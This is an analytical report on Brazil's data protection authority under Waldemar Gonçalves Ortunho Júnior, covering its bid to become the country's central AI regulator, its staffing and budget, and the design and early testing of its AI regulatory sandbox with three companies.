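# The AI regulatory sandbox and generative AI studies of Brazil's data protection authority under Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior

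## The data protection authority and its claim to oversee AI

The Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD, National Data Protection Agency) is the federal body that enforces Brazil's general data protection law, Law 13,709 of 2018, known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD. The law binds companies and public bodies, and gives people rights over what those organisations do with their personal data. The ANPD writes the detailed rules under the law, investigates breaches and imposes penalties. Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior was its first president, from November 2020 to November 2026.

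In those six years the ANPD also tried to become Brazil's main supervisor of artificial intelligence, and argued for the role before Congress. It ran a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and published studies of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

### From a small authority to an agency

Ortunho is an army reserve colonel and electronic engineer who worked in telecommunications and headed the state company Telebras before President Jair Bolsonaro chose him for the ANPD. His appointment was contentious. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD com 78% dos processos sancionadores*, recalls the objection that military men sat on the first board of a body meant to protect fundamental rights.

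The ANPD had few resources when Ortunho took it over. Congress created it in 2019 on condition that it add no new spending, and it opened in November 2020 with five directors and 36 posts, inside the Presidency of the Republic. Ortunho (2025), in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, described to the Chamber of Deputies how its legal standing then rose in steps. A constitutional amendment of February 2022 made data protection a fundamental right. A law of October 2022 turned the ANPD into a special autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality. In September 2025 a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency. On the same day, Brazil enacted the ECA Digital, a law on the protection of children online, and the government put the ANPD in charge of enforcing it. Under *Decreto 12.881* (2026), of 18 March, the agency exercises its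 powers in full. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, welcomed the change, saying it widens the ANPD's capacity to enforce and makes data protection a permanent public policy.

Ortunho left on 6 November 2026. Iagê Zendron Miola, one of the directors, has signed the ANPD's orders as interim president since then. Santiago (2026), in *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog*, reported in July that the choice of successors had stalled and that the term of another long-serving director, Miriam Wimmer, would end on 15 December. Her departure would leave two of the four directors whom the ANPD listed in August, unless the government names successors or temporary substitutes first.

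### What the LGPD already covers

The ANPD's penalties range from a warning through fines to a temporary ban on using the data. Ortunho told a Senate hearing on 17 October 2023 that fines were limited to 2% of the previous year's revenue, up to R$50 million, for each infringement (transcript in Senado Federal, *40ª Reunião da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura*, 2023). The total for several infringements can therefore be well above R$50 million. In August 2026 the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok R$153.7 million over its handling of the data of children and adolescents, and its owner, ByteDance, agreed to a plan to correct the faults.

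The LGPD regulates the processing of personal data, whatever the technology, so it covers AI when a company trains a model on people's records or uses one to score them. Article 20 is the clearest case. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect a person's interests, including decisions that define a professional, consumer or credit profile. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it, the applicant may ask for a review and for clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind the refusal. The bank must supply that information, subject to its trade secrets. If it withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

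The article has gaps. The word "solely" leaves room for a company to add a clerk at the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. The review need not involve a person, because Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement after Congress voted for it in 2019. A chatbot that produces a false statement about someone may not have made a "decision", though the LGPD's other rules on personal data may still apply. The law does not cover AI systems that handle no personal data, such as one that inspects welds in a factory.

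Within those limits, the ANPD can do quite a lot to oversee AI without an AI law. *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026) describes the ANPD's investigation of facial recognition in Paraná's public schools. In a 52-page technical note, the ANPD rejected the state's legal justification for using the technology on pupils. It also found that the state had not shown that the systems were secure or brought any benefit, and it accused the state education department of obstructing the inspection. The state may now face penalties.

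### The AI bill

A general AI law would fill the gaps. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, working from a draft by a commission of jurists. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president, Hugo Motta, put off a vote in June 2026. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026) reported that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The most recent status report from the Senate's news service,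 Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), published on 1 October, lists the bill as under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached.

The bill gives the ANPD a large but not exclusive role. Palma (2025), in *Opinião Legal*, reads the bill as making the ANPD the coordinator of a new national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The ANPD would also issue general rules on AI for the whole country and act as the residual regulator for economic activities that have no regulator of their own. Sector authorities would continue to regulate their own sectors. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) has endorsed the decentralised design and the choice of the ANPD as coordinator.

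### The argument for a central regulator

That role is close to the one the ANPD argued for in two 2023 papers, which the ANPD (2024) dates to 6 July and 17 October. ANPD staff wrote the papers, which are more detailed than anything Ortunho said in public.

The first paper, *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023), was published in a law journal. It examined where the bill overlaps with the LGPD: the rights of individuals, high-risk AI systems that process personal data, and the duties of internal governance. From this overlap, it concluded that the ANPD was the "key authority" for regulating AI. The second paper, Technical Note 16/2023, went further. In it, the ANPD argued that it was the ideal central authority, according to Mondaq's *ANPD's compiled technical notes in 2023*. The note also described a model of four complementary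 bodies: the executive branch would set AI policy, the ANPD would be the central regulator, a forum would bring in the sector regulators, and a consultative council would take input from outside interests.

Ortunho appeared before the Senate's infrastructure committee on the same day as that note. AI took up only a few sentences of his talk. He said that any matter involving personal data belongs to the ANPD, whatever the technology, and called the ANPD a "natural authority" for AI as a whole. He pointed to automated decisions as a task the law had already given it, and warned that a second authority with so much overlap could create unwanted conflicts.

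In his slides for the Chamber in December 2025, Ortunho listed among the ANPD's prospects its preparation to be the central regulator in the SIA, working with ministries and sector regulators. He cited the sandbox and the generative AI study as examples of its work on technology, and mentioned an international award for them. His later public remarks were mostly about other subjects. In September 2026 he told the magazine Veja that charges of censorship came from people opposed to the ANPD's enforcement work, as *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por ‘superpoderes’ e defende cerco às redes* (Motta, 2026) reported. "We are an organ of the state," he said. The dispute was over social networks, but the ANPD can expect the same charge as it seeks broad powers over AI.

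The overlap between AI and personal data is a good argument for giving the ANPD a large share of AI oversight. A separate AI authority would have to rule on many of the credit-scoring and facial recognition systems that the ANPD already handles, and companies could receive conflicting decisions. But the overlap alone does not justify making the ANPD the central AI authority.

One group of critics disputes that step. In a commentary on the bill carried by RedeGN, a Brazilian news site, one critic argues that the text gives data protection too much weight. The critic accepts that data protection and AI overlap, but thinks data protection should count for no more than intellectual property or the treatment of non-personal data. The critic also argues that putting it at the centre causes conceptual confusion and even harms the ANPD by undermining its position as an independent, technology-neutral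 regulator.

At a hearing summarised by the Câmara dos Deputados, one speaker called for sector agencies alongside a central regulator because the uses of AI differ so much between fields. The bill largely accepts this point. But as residual regulator, the ANPD would have sole charge of activities that no specialist agency covers, so it would have no such agency's expertise to draw on.

The business law firm BMA complains that the ANPD has been asking companies for studies and measurements that no statute requires, and that it often changes the rules. A company facing a new AI law would want to know in advance what its regulator expects, and the ANPD has not yet said what it expects on AI.

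### Staff, money and results

The most obvious objection is the ANPD's lack of capacity, which Ortunho raised himself in 2023. He told senators that four people were too few to supervise a subject that affects every organisation in the country. At the time the ANPD had 119 staff on loan from other public bodies. Four worked on monitoring, three or four on sanctions and four on security incidents. He noted that the British authority had more than 900 people for a population of 70 million. He had tried and failed to get an internal auditor, and staff the ANPD had trained kept leaving for better posts at other bodies.

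The numbers have changed a lot since then, especially in the past year. The budgets and the figures up to 2025 are the ones Ortunho gave the Chamber. Queiroz takes the last staff figure from the ANPD's six-year report.

| Year | Staff | Budget (R$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | – |
| 2022 | 77 | 38.1 |
| 2023 | 121 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 141 | 23.9 |
| 2025 | 157 | 14.0 |
| 2026 | 412 (October) | 15.6 (planned) |

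Of the 412 staff, 188 are on secondment and 171 are on temporary contracts, so 87% are there temporarily. The government created a career of 200 permanent specialist posts in 2025, but they can be filled only through a public examination. The first is only now under way. Gullino (2026) reported in *ANPD confirma banca do seu primeiro concurso, com 50 vagas imediatas* on 1 December that the ANPD had chosen an examining board, with 50 places to fill immediately and exams in 2027.

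The ANPD's funding has moved in the opposite direction. For 2026 the government proposed about R$15.5 million in discretionary spending for the ANPD, the lowest of the twelve agencies that Ortunho compared. The water agency, the next lowest, was to get R$29.6 million, and the telecommunications agency R$205 million. Pay is a related difficulty. In late November the ANPD opened the post of head of security incidents to outsiders. Queiroz (2026) calculated in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* that the salary was about half the midpoint for a comparable private-sector manager.

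The ANPD has tried to build up its technical knowledge in other ways. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reports that its innovation laboratory is setting up an AI centre to provide computing infrastructure and trained people. Lucas Anjos, the superintendent in charge, said the enforcement and rule-making teams needed this whatever Congress did with the AI bills. Queiroz (2026), in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*, found that the ANPD also buys expertise through a United Nations Development Programme project, with five individual consultancies of R$82,846.72 each for studies on AI and other subjects at the core of its work. This is a sensible way to get studies written, but the knowledge may not stay at the ANPD after the consultants leave.

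The six-year report lists 36 sanction proceedings since November 2020, of which the ANPD had concluded eight by October 2026. Queiroz stresses the other 28. Many of the cases seem to be recent, which makes that figure a little less damning, since Ortunho's slides from December 2025 showed only six sanctions applied and five under analysis. The make-up of the caseload is more telling. The ANPD checked whether 56 organisations had appointed a data protection officer and opened a channel for the public, and 21 of the 36 proceedings were against organisations that did not answer its requests during that exercise. That leaves 15 proceedings in six years for everything else, including the harder questions of misuse and security.

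The ANPD argues in its defence that penalties are the wrong measure. Under what it calls responsive enforcement, it monitors, guides and corrects, and punishes only when those steps fail. Ortunho told the senators that other agencies' experience had shown fines do not always have the desired effect, and that some companies owe their regulator more in fines than they are worth. The ANPD therefore keeps talking as long as the other side shows good will. He gave the example of data sharing between WhatsApp and Facebook in 2021, when the ANPD worked with prosecutors and the consumer and competition authorities, and Facebook changed its platform internationally to meet a Brazilian demand for transparency.

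The exercise with the 56 organisations gives this argument some support, since 27 of them complied fully without any sanction. But a regulator that puts guidance first needs to issue that guidance and show that it works. As Queiroz points out, showing that it works requires figures on how many organisations corrected their practices.

The ANPD's record is weakest on rulemaking. By October 2026, two of the 19 items on its 2025–2026 regulatory agenda were complete or closed, 16 were in progress, including the one on AI, and one had not begun. The AI item is meant to settle how Article 20 applies, and how the LGPD's principles and legal grounds apply to the training and use of AI systems. Machado and Vieira (2026) record in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* that the project began in May 2024 and that technical staff were still drafting the text on 30 June 2026. By then the ANPD had gathered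 outside opinion (from 124 participants, according to its *Nota Técnica 12*, 2026) but had not completed the internal consultation or the impact analysis. Ortunho had told the Senate in 2023 that making a rule takes six to twelve months.

Three projects under the new children's law, all begun after September 2025, had finished their impact analyses by early June 2026. The ANPD can evidently move fast when a statute has just come into force and political pressure is high, so the delay on AI does not come from a general inability to write rules. Work on AI had to wait for these projects, and implementing an AI law would require the same staff.

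The ANPD's readiness to oversee AI therefore depends on its legal powers, its technical knowledge, its staff, and working methods it has tested on real systems. The sandbox and the generative AI studies are mainly relevant to its technical knowledge and working methods.

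## The 2023 call for contributions and the sandbox rules that followed

In software development, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without risk to the rest of a system. Regulators have borrowed the word for trials of new products. Typically the regulator publishes its terms, companies apply, and the regulator picks a few and agrees a test plan with each. The companies test their products under supervision for a fixed period, and the regulator then evaluates and reports on the results. Companies get advice on how the law applies to something new, while the regulator can closely examine products it would otherwise learn about through complaints and inspections.

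Many sandboxes also relax rules during the trial, and Brazil's startup law of 2021, Complementary Law 182, allows for this. The law, as quoted in *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD* (Wimmer, 2024), defines a sandbox as a set of simplified conditions under which companies receive temporary authorisation to test experimental technologies and business models. The regulator must state which rules it is suspending and for how long. The ANPD adopted a looser definition for its own programme, which a regulator could meet without suspending any rules. *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023) describes a sandbox as "a collaborative experimentation between the regulator, the regulated entity and other stakeholders" to test innovations against the regulatory framework with a structured method.

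### The call for contributions

The ANPD's staff prepared the call for contributions with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. CAF had worked on sandboxes elsewhere in the region and supplied its methods. The ANPD also studied programmes run by data protection authorities in Colombia, the United Kingdom, Norway, Singapore and France. None of these programmes had yet tested algorithmic transparency in generative AI, according to Guedes and colleagues.

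The call lists 2 October 2023 as its opening date, but the ANPD (2023) announced it on 3 October, with a deadline of 1 November. On 31 October, the ANPD extended the deadline to 1 December to give organisations more time, as Legismap's *Novo prazo para contribuições vai até 1º de dezembro* reported.

Guedes and colleagues give three purposes for the sandbox. The ANPD wanted to watch closely how AI systems use personal data, with what safeguards and on what legal grounds. It wanted evidence for future rules, because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. It also wanted to reinforce its role as the "potential central authority for AI regulation in Brazil" by demonstrating its expertise through supervising AI in the sandbox. This political purpose could undermine the search for evidence, because a regulator that runs a trial to support its own claim to power has a reason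 to present the trial as a success, while some of the most useful findings may be failures. Ortunho did not mention the political purpose in his launch statement, in which he said, "The sandbox will both foster innovation and protect fundamental rights."

The ANPD proposed to admit systems that use machine learning, including generative AI. The call describes machine learning as built on neural networks, but many of the models that score loan applicants are regressions or decision trees. These are also machine learning, and the distinction matters for transparency because they are often much easier to explain.

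The legal question was how the duty to inform people about automated decisions, in Article 20 of the LGPD, applies to generative AI. Guedes and colleagues point out that companies have to provide this information only when people ask for it. They also distinguish transparency from interpretability and explainability. Interpretability is how far a human can understand a given decision or model. Explainability means summarising the reasons for a system's behaviour in a form that is useful to citizens. The LGPD mentions neither, while the AI bill, as it stood in 2023, included a right to an explanation. The ANPD wanted to see how the bill and the LGPD would fit together.

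Two of the call's examples show why the question is difficult. The Dutch tax authorities looked for benefit fraud with a machine learning system that treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as warning signs. Tens of thousands of families were wrongly penalised. Such a family needs to know the criteria, and Article 20 would give it a right to them if no official had taken part in the decision. At a cancer hospital in Barretos, in São Paulo state, a generative model searches doctors' notes for symptoms they might have missed. The doctor still decides on the treatment, so Article 20 probably does not apply, although patients may have just as much interest in knowing how the system works.

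The call put 17 questions to the public. They asked whether to admit systems already in use or only those in development, whether public bodies and large companies should take part, and how to protect the people whose data the companies would use. Question 12 asked whether the sandbox should suspend current rules or adopt a different model. The call also proposed a timetable of 18 to 24 months: two to three for applications, one or two for training, nine to twelve for testing and six to nine for evaluation. (The upper figures add up to 26.)

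### What the contributors asked for

The ANPD received 71 contributions. According to Legismap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*, 35 came from private companies or business groups, 15 from individual citizens, ten from civil society, six from universities and other academic bodies, and five from the public sector. Sixty-six came from Brazil and five from abroad. These figures date from before the ANPD finished its analysis, which it later corrected twice, so the breakdown may have changed. The ANPD's *Edital de Convocação nº 001/2024* (2025) gives the same total.

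About half of the contributions came from business, and some of the answers reflect typical business concerns. PFE/ANPD (2024), an opinion by the ANPD's legal office, quotes the staff's analysis of them. The question on algorithmic transparency drew 63 answers. Several respondents asked the ANPD to protect trade secrets, to explain how algorithmic transparency differs from the LGPD's general principle of transparency, and to define more clearly when a decision is "solely" automated. Some also wanted the sandbox to cover more than Article 20. Of the 69 answers on who should take part, 64 favoured admitting both public and private bodies.

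The Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio) and the economic regulation laboratory at Rio de Janeiro State University's law school (UERJ) made a joint submission. ITS Rio's *Consulta Pública Sandbox Regulatório* calls regulatory sandboxes important tools. However, the ANPD's legal powers limited what it could offer companies in a sandbox. Suppose a bank wants to test a chatbot that advises customers on loans. The ANPD can tell the bank how to handle customers' data and can choose to correct mistakes under the LGPD instead of punishing them, but it cannot exempt the bank from the central bank's rules or consumer law. If the ANPD promised "flexibility" without naming the rules it covered, the bank would not know what it was being offered.

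The ANPD later addressed much of this by requiring every project to process personal data, because it has no authority over AI systems that do not, and by specifying which of its procedures would apply to infringements.

The ANPD also accepted the demand to admit both the public and private sectors, and gave priority to generative AI, public bodies and startups. At one contributor's suggestion, it added a rule that taking part does not certify a company's compliance with the law. On question 12, the ANPD decided against suspending the LGPD or participants' responsibilities under it. Its staff argued that the ANPD needed to study how the law applies to AI, which would be hard to do if the trial suspended it. The ANPD also declined to provide money, computing infrastructure or cloud services.

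### From proposal to public notice

In 2023 the ANPD expected to issue a regulation on sandboxes before starting one, which its legal office considered prudent but not essential. In August 2024 the office concluded that a public notice was enough, because the startup law already generally authorises public bodies to run sandboxes and the ANPD did not intend to suspend any rules. The ANPD also planned to use the results in the impact analysis required before its rule on AI, and its internal procedures let staff gather evidence for such an analysis by any means they consider relevant. The office saw the pilot as a way to learn what a permanent regulation should contain, but made its approval conditional on a long list of changes.

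Wimmer drew the case by lot in November 2024 and signed her vote on 2 January 2025. The ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 1/2025* (2025) records that the board voted on 6 and 7 January, with three votes in all. Ortunho and another director, Arthur Sabbat, agreed with her.

The design had changed considerably since the call:

| | 2023 call | 2024 draft | Text approved in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
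| Length | 18–24 months | Up to 24 months, plus up to 12 more | 20 months |
| Participants | Not fixed | Up to three | Up to three |
| Generative AI, public bodies, startups | Open question | At least one place for each | Extra points for each |
| LGPD | Suspension of some rules possible | Fully in force | Fully in force |
| Infringements during tests | Possibly no immediate sanctions | No fines if the participant acts in good faith | No sanction proceedings if the participant acts in good faith |

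The sandbox is mainly for testing technologies or business models that promote algorithmic transparency. The 2024 draft defined this as technical and administrative measures in computer systems that satisfy the LGPD. Wimmer rewrote the definition, and in the approved text it means making available clear, adequate and accessible information on the criteria and procedures an AI system uses, so that people can better understand its results and decisions. The new wording is better because it focuses on the information people receive, so a system with elaborate internal documentation that no customer sees would not qualify. It also covers "results" as well as decisions, so it can include a chatbot's answers, whose status under Article 20 is doubtful. Projects may also test related safeguards, such as using as little personal data as possible or preventing discrimination.

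A committee of three to six ANPD staff chooses the participants, monitors the tests and writes the final report. It scores projects on criteria including innovation, the use of techniques that promote transparency, and social benefit. Projects involving generative AI get extra points, as do those from startups and public bodies.

Under the 2024 draft, as ANPD staff described it, at least one participant would have had to meet each of these three conditions. Extra points are fairer to strong applicants, because a weak project cannot get in just by being the only one of its kind. But they do not guarantee a mix, and the ANPD chose three private companies. It is therefore unlikely to learn much from the sandbox about state-run systems, such as the facial recognition in Paraná's schools. The extra points may well have affected who was chosen, since only a tenth of a point separates third place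 from fourth in the ANPD's *Resultado final* (2025). Such small margins also make the right of appeal important. The legal office had advised that someone other than the committee should hear appeals, but Wimmer's text gives them to the committee.

The earlier draft barred directors and enforcement staff from the committee, but Wimmer's version lists the board and the enforcement department among those that should preferably be represented. This lets the ANPD's inspectors learn directly from the tests, which is one of the more practical ways the sandbox could prepare the agency to oversee AI. However, a company may be less frank with people who could later investigate it.

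### What the ANPD relaxes

Participants must obey the LGPD throughout. Under Article 29 of the approved text, the ANPD responds to infringements found during the tests with guidance and prevention, two procedures already in its enforcement rules. Guidance consists of advice and education, while prevention means working out measures with the company to bring it back into compliance or to avoid harm. The ANPD will not open sanction proceedings over the technology under test as long as the company keeps to the notice and follows the ANPD's instructions promptly and in good faith.

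If a participating company's chatbot revealed one person's data to another during a test, for example, the company would still have broken the law. The ANPD would tell the company to fix the fault. If the company hid the leak or ignored the instruction, it would lose its protection.

This is much narrower than what the ANPD had contemplated in 2023, because the agency kept the protection from sanctions but dropped the suspension of rules. Guedes and colleagues had written that sandboxes can "temporarily suspend certain mandatory provisions", though they added that this is not always necessary.

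The ANPD's own legal office, PFE/ANPD, worried that the rules would shield companies too much. The 2024 draft promised that participants who followed the rules in good faith would not be fined. PFE/ANPD objected that the ANPD could not properly rule out penalties in advance, since it has to judge each infringement on its circumstances. It recommended deleting the clause or replacing it with a plain statement that participants could face sanctions. The approved text instead broadens the protection, ruling out the whole proceeding and not only the fine. In her vote, Wimmer relied on the startup law and on a guide from the Attorney-General's Office, which favours guidance over punishment in sandboxes, but she did not answer the lawyers' objection to ruling out penalties in advance.

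In practice, though, Article 29 gives participants fairly limited protection. It covers only the tests, and the notice excludes projects that test on the market or in settings open to the public, so few people should be exposed. Anyone who is harmed can still sue, because civil liability comes from the general law. The ANPD can also remove a participant after hearing its side. Outside the sandbox, the ANPD already prefers correction to punishment, so participants gain less than the article suggests. The main weakness is that the ANPD judges whether a participant has acted in good faith, and it has an interest in the programme going well.

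The complaint that the sandbox offers companies too little is more persuasive. In finance, a sandbox can let a company sell a product that would otherwise need a licence. The LGPD does not require a licence for AI products, so the ANPD has none to waive. Participants pay their own costs, get no certificate and cannot try the product on the open market. The ban on open-market trials protects the public, but it also removes much of a sandbox's value to a business. The Attorney-General's guide itself describes sandboxes as testing products in a real environment with users and consumers.

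Participants do get 20 months of contact with the regulator over an article whose meaning it has yet to settle. This has some value for a startup with no legal department, but a large company that can pay for its own legal advice has less reason to show the ANPD its systems. Wimmer also made it easier to apply by extending the application period from 15 days to 45 and removing a requirement for managers and controlling shareholders to declare a clean record. Staff had copied that requirement from the sandboxes of the insurance and land transport regulators without explaining why the ANPD needed it. The terms were good enough to fill the programme's three places, since six companies passed the assessment.

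### A late start

In February 2024 Ortunho forecast that the sandbox would launch by December. In late November the ANPD was still inviting universities and public institutions to help run it, according to DataGuidance's *ANPD invites universities to collaborate in AI and data protection regulatory sandbox* (2024). The ANPD published the call for participants on 27 June 2025, according to its *Formulário de Inscrição (Edital 02/2025)* (2025). Applications closed on 10 August, as reported in ABES's *ANPD publica edital para participação em sandbox regulatório experimental em inteligência artificial* (2025), and Digital Policy Alert (2025) dates the final selection to 14 October. The call therefore came about six months after Ortunho's forecast launch date, and the ANPD confirmed participants more than nine months after that date.

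The public consultation explains little of the delay, since it had closed before Ortunho made his forecast. Drafting and legal review took up most of 2024. The gap of nearly six months between the board's approval and the notice is harder to explain. Wimmer had asked for a quick vote because the matter was urgent, and her text needed little more than dates before publication. The search for partners may explain part of the gap.

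The delay weakened one of the main reasons for the sandbox. The ANPD had justified it as a source of evidence for the AI item on its 2023–2024 regulatory agenda, but that agenda expired before the notice came out. Work on the AI rule began in May 2024, 17 months before the ANPD chose the companies whose tests were supposed to inform the rule.

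## How the sandbox tests AI systems and what it has reported

Seventeen organisations applied for the sandbox's three places. In the final results of October 2025, the ANPD ranked Metatext first with 17.24 points, Synapse second with 16.33, IA Greenworld third with 14.10 and Prevvine fourth with 14.00. But when testing began in March 2026, Prevvine was taking part and IA Greenworld was not. Prevvine was the obvious replacement because it was next in the ranking. The ANPD's documents on the tests list Prevvine as a participant but do not mention IA Greenworld or give a reason for the change.

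None of the 17 applicants was a large developer of AI models. The one federal ministry that applied, the ministry for regional development, was ineligible.

### The three systems

Metatext makes Guardion.AI, a security platform that controls risks in generative AI and in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Synapse's Trajetto uses real-time data to manage passenger flow on railways. Prevvine's STAIDOC is a medical system adapted to Brazil and built on large language models, which generate text.

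Trajetto raises the most obvious privacy problem because it uses location data and camera images. Synapse is developing it with Insper, a business school in São Paulo. Steiw (2025) explains in *Inovação com propósito* that tracking people around a city increases the risk of intruding on their privacy, so the trial is starting in a controlled environment.

None of the three systems is a clear case of an automated decision under Article 20. Trajetto mainly deals with crowds, STAIDOC gives medical answers, and Guardion.AI supervises other AI systems. They fit the sandbox's broader definition of algorithmic transparency, but they are an odd set of cases for an agency that wants to learn how Article 20 works in practice.

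### Who does the testing

CIAAM/USP, the University of São Paulo's centre for AI and machine learning, is the ANPD's partner and carries out most of the testing work. According to the ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem*, CIAAM/USP designed the testing method and the ANPD's sandbox committee validated it. CIAAM/USP also runs the tests and drafts the forms, which the ANPD checks before the companies receive them. The ANPD also attends many of the meetings and comments on the findings.

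The same document lists 13 people at CIAAM/USP, compared with six on the ANPD's committee and two on its supervision team. Using a university for the technical work makes sense, because an agency with the ANPD's budget would struggle to acquire the same testing skills and equipment. But six of the 13 researchers work on regulation, and one of the forms covers Article 20 and ends with a section for recommendations to the ANPD. The ANPD therefore seems to be relying on outside help to interpret the law it enforces, as well as to test software.

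This arrangement gives the ANPD access to expertise that belongs mostly to the university. ANPD staff can learn a lot from the meetings and reviewing the results, though probably less than they would by running the tests themselves. The ANPD appears to recognise this gap, since it is setting up the AI centre that Lobato described.

The ANPD and the university also have close ties. Lucas Anjos, who sits on the sandbox committee, wrote a conference paper with CIAAM/USP's coordinator and both of the project's international consultants (Oliveira, Veiga and colleagues, 2025). Such ties help the two institutions share knowledge, but they make the committee a less independent check on the university's work.

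### The testing method

Each company first wrote a sandbox plan with CIAAM/USP's support. The plan describes the system, its risks, the tests for each cycle and the information the company regards as a trade secret. It becomes binding once the committee approves it.

The company also wrote a discontinuity plan for ending the test safely. The plan must include a timetable, measures to protect people's rights, a way to audit the shutdown and a decision on what happens to the personal data afterwards. Synapse, for example, would have to decide whether to delete any camera images it still held.

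There are six testing cycles. The first was for preparation, and each of the other five has three phases.

In the pre-test phase, CIAAM/USP collects or updates information on four subjects:

- how the system works, including its data, its security, the outside services it depends on and the situations in which nobody should use it;
- how mature the technology is, on a nine-level scale that runs from basic research to a system proven in use;
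- which other regulators have a say;
- what the company tells users and the people whose data it processes, including under Article 20.

On transparency, the ANPD distinguishes a technical explanation for auditors and regulators from a plainer one for users. A diagram of the model's architecture might satisfy an auditor, but a patient would need to know what information the system used and how far to trust its answer.

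In the test phase, the researchers run tests chosen for each system, which can include red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers then place each risk on a heat map according to its likelihood and impact. If both were rated from 1 to 5 and multiplied, a leak of medical records with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 would score 10. If better access controls reduced the likelihood to 1, the remaining risk would score 5. The researchers also record whether the company has made each improvement, is working on it, has only planned it or cannot prove it. They discuss the results at a meeting with the company and the committee.

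In the post-test phase, each company receives an opinion that guides its next cycle. The ANPD and the companies record what they have learned, and the discontinuity plan is updated.

CIAAM/USP sorts the evidence into six groups of indicators:

- technical functioning;
- data, privacy and security;
- technological maturity;
- the realism of the tests and the expected benefits;
- risks and the effect of measures to reduce them;
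- governance, transparency and what the regulator has learned.

Where possible, each indicator has a starting value and a value for every cycle, so the ANPD can see whether a system is improving. The researchers compare a company's claims with its documents and the test results, and any mismatch becomes an issue for the next cycle. This comparison is probably the most valuable part of the method, because a regulator that only reads forms has to rely on what companies choose to tell it.

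CIAAM/USP also assesses all three companies against an ethics framework based on recommendations from UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture organisation. The ANPD says it chose this framework because the framework does not depend on a particular technology and Brazil has already adopted UNESCO's AI principles in its own documents.

Rijo (2026), in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100*, reports that human dignity and fundamental rights count for 20 of the 100 points. Accountability, impact assessment, fairness and transparency count for 15 each, and technical security and proportionality for 10 each. The stated minimum for continuing is 50.

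The weights are a little surprising for a sandbox mainly about algorithmic transparency, because a company judged on its total score alone could score zero for transparency and still pass comfortably. The framework goes well beyond the LGPD, so a low score does not mean a company has broken the law.

### An example: testing the medical model

Prevvine's test uses HarpIA, an open-source tool that researchers at the University of São Paulo built to evaluate language models. One part of HarpIA runs automatic tests and another, HarpIA Survey, organises human evaluation. The ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* describes how the team prepared the test.

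The researchers first connected STAIDOC to HarpIA Survey, which took three rounds of adjustments. They then set up a questionnaire for judging the model's answers. Five health professionals from different parts of Brazil were to write 30 prompts each, 150 in all. For example, a doctor might ask about the dose of a drug for a patient with kidney disease, then judge whether the answer was correct and clear. HarpIA keeps the prompt, the answer and the judgement so that others can check them later. Prevvine is not allowed to update STAIDOC during a round of testing, because the answers would then come from different versions.

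This kind of test works well for finding common faults. If STAIDOC often leaves out its sources or uses language that patients would not understand, five professionals should notice within 150 answers. They can also run the same prompts on a later version to see whether Prevvine has fixed the problem.

The test is much weaker at detecting rare errors, which matter a great deal in medicine. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 200, there is a 47% chance that 150 questions would produce no dangerous answers. Even 150 good answers would show only that the error rate was probably below about 2%, and only if the questions were a random sample of real use. They are not, because the testers write them, and health professionals may phrase their questions more precisely than patients would.

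A sample of 150 is too small to compare the model's performance across many specialties or groups of patients. If each professional judges only their own prompts, it will also be unclear whether another professional would have agreed. The researchers can learn little from good answers about how Prevvine handles personal data, so they need other evidence for that.

The questionnaire has another weakness. The meeting schedule in the ANPD's report indicates that Prevvine's own team was to write it and present it to CIAAM/USP. The company knows its product best, but it also has an interest in which questions the evaluators ask. CIAAM/USP could reduce this problem by adding its own questions.

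### The first report: preparation

The ANPD published its first monitoring report on 2 July 2026, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*. Cycle 1 had begun on 18 March and did not include full testing of any of the three systems.

Synapse and CIAAM/USP set up a secure connection and a dedicated machine, and agreed on fixed times for sending data. Synapse also shared its main algorithms and its method for disguising people's identities.

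Metatext made less progress. The ANPD reduced the scope of its tests so that the company could take part. The tests now focus on how transparent Guardion.AI is and whether the bank customer data Metatext receives is anonymous. CIAAM/USP was still working out how to test this and whether HarpIA would be suitable.

The ANPD listed subjects to examine later. For Prevvine, these included clearer explanations, traceable information and a way to review the model's answers. For Synapse, they included data governance, security and risk documentation. The ANPD stressed that these points were "not definitive conclusions" about whether the systems comply with the law.

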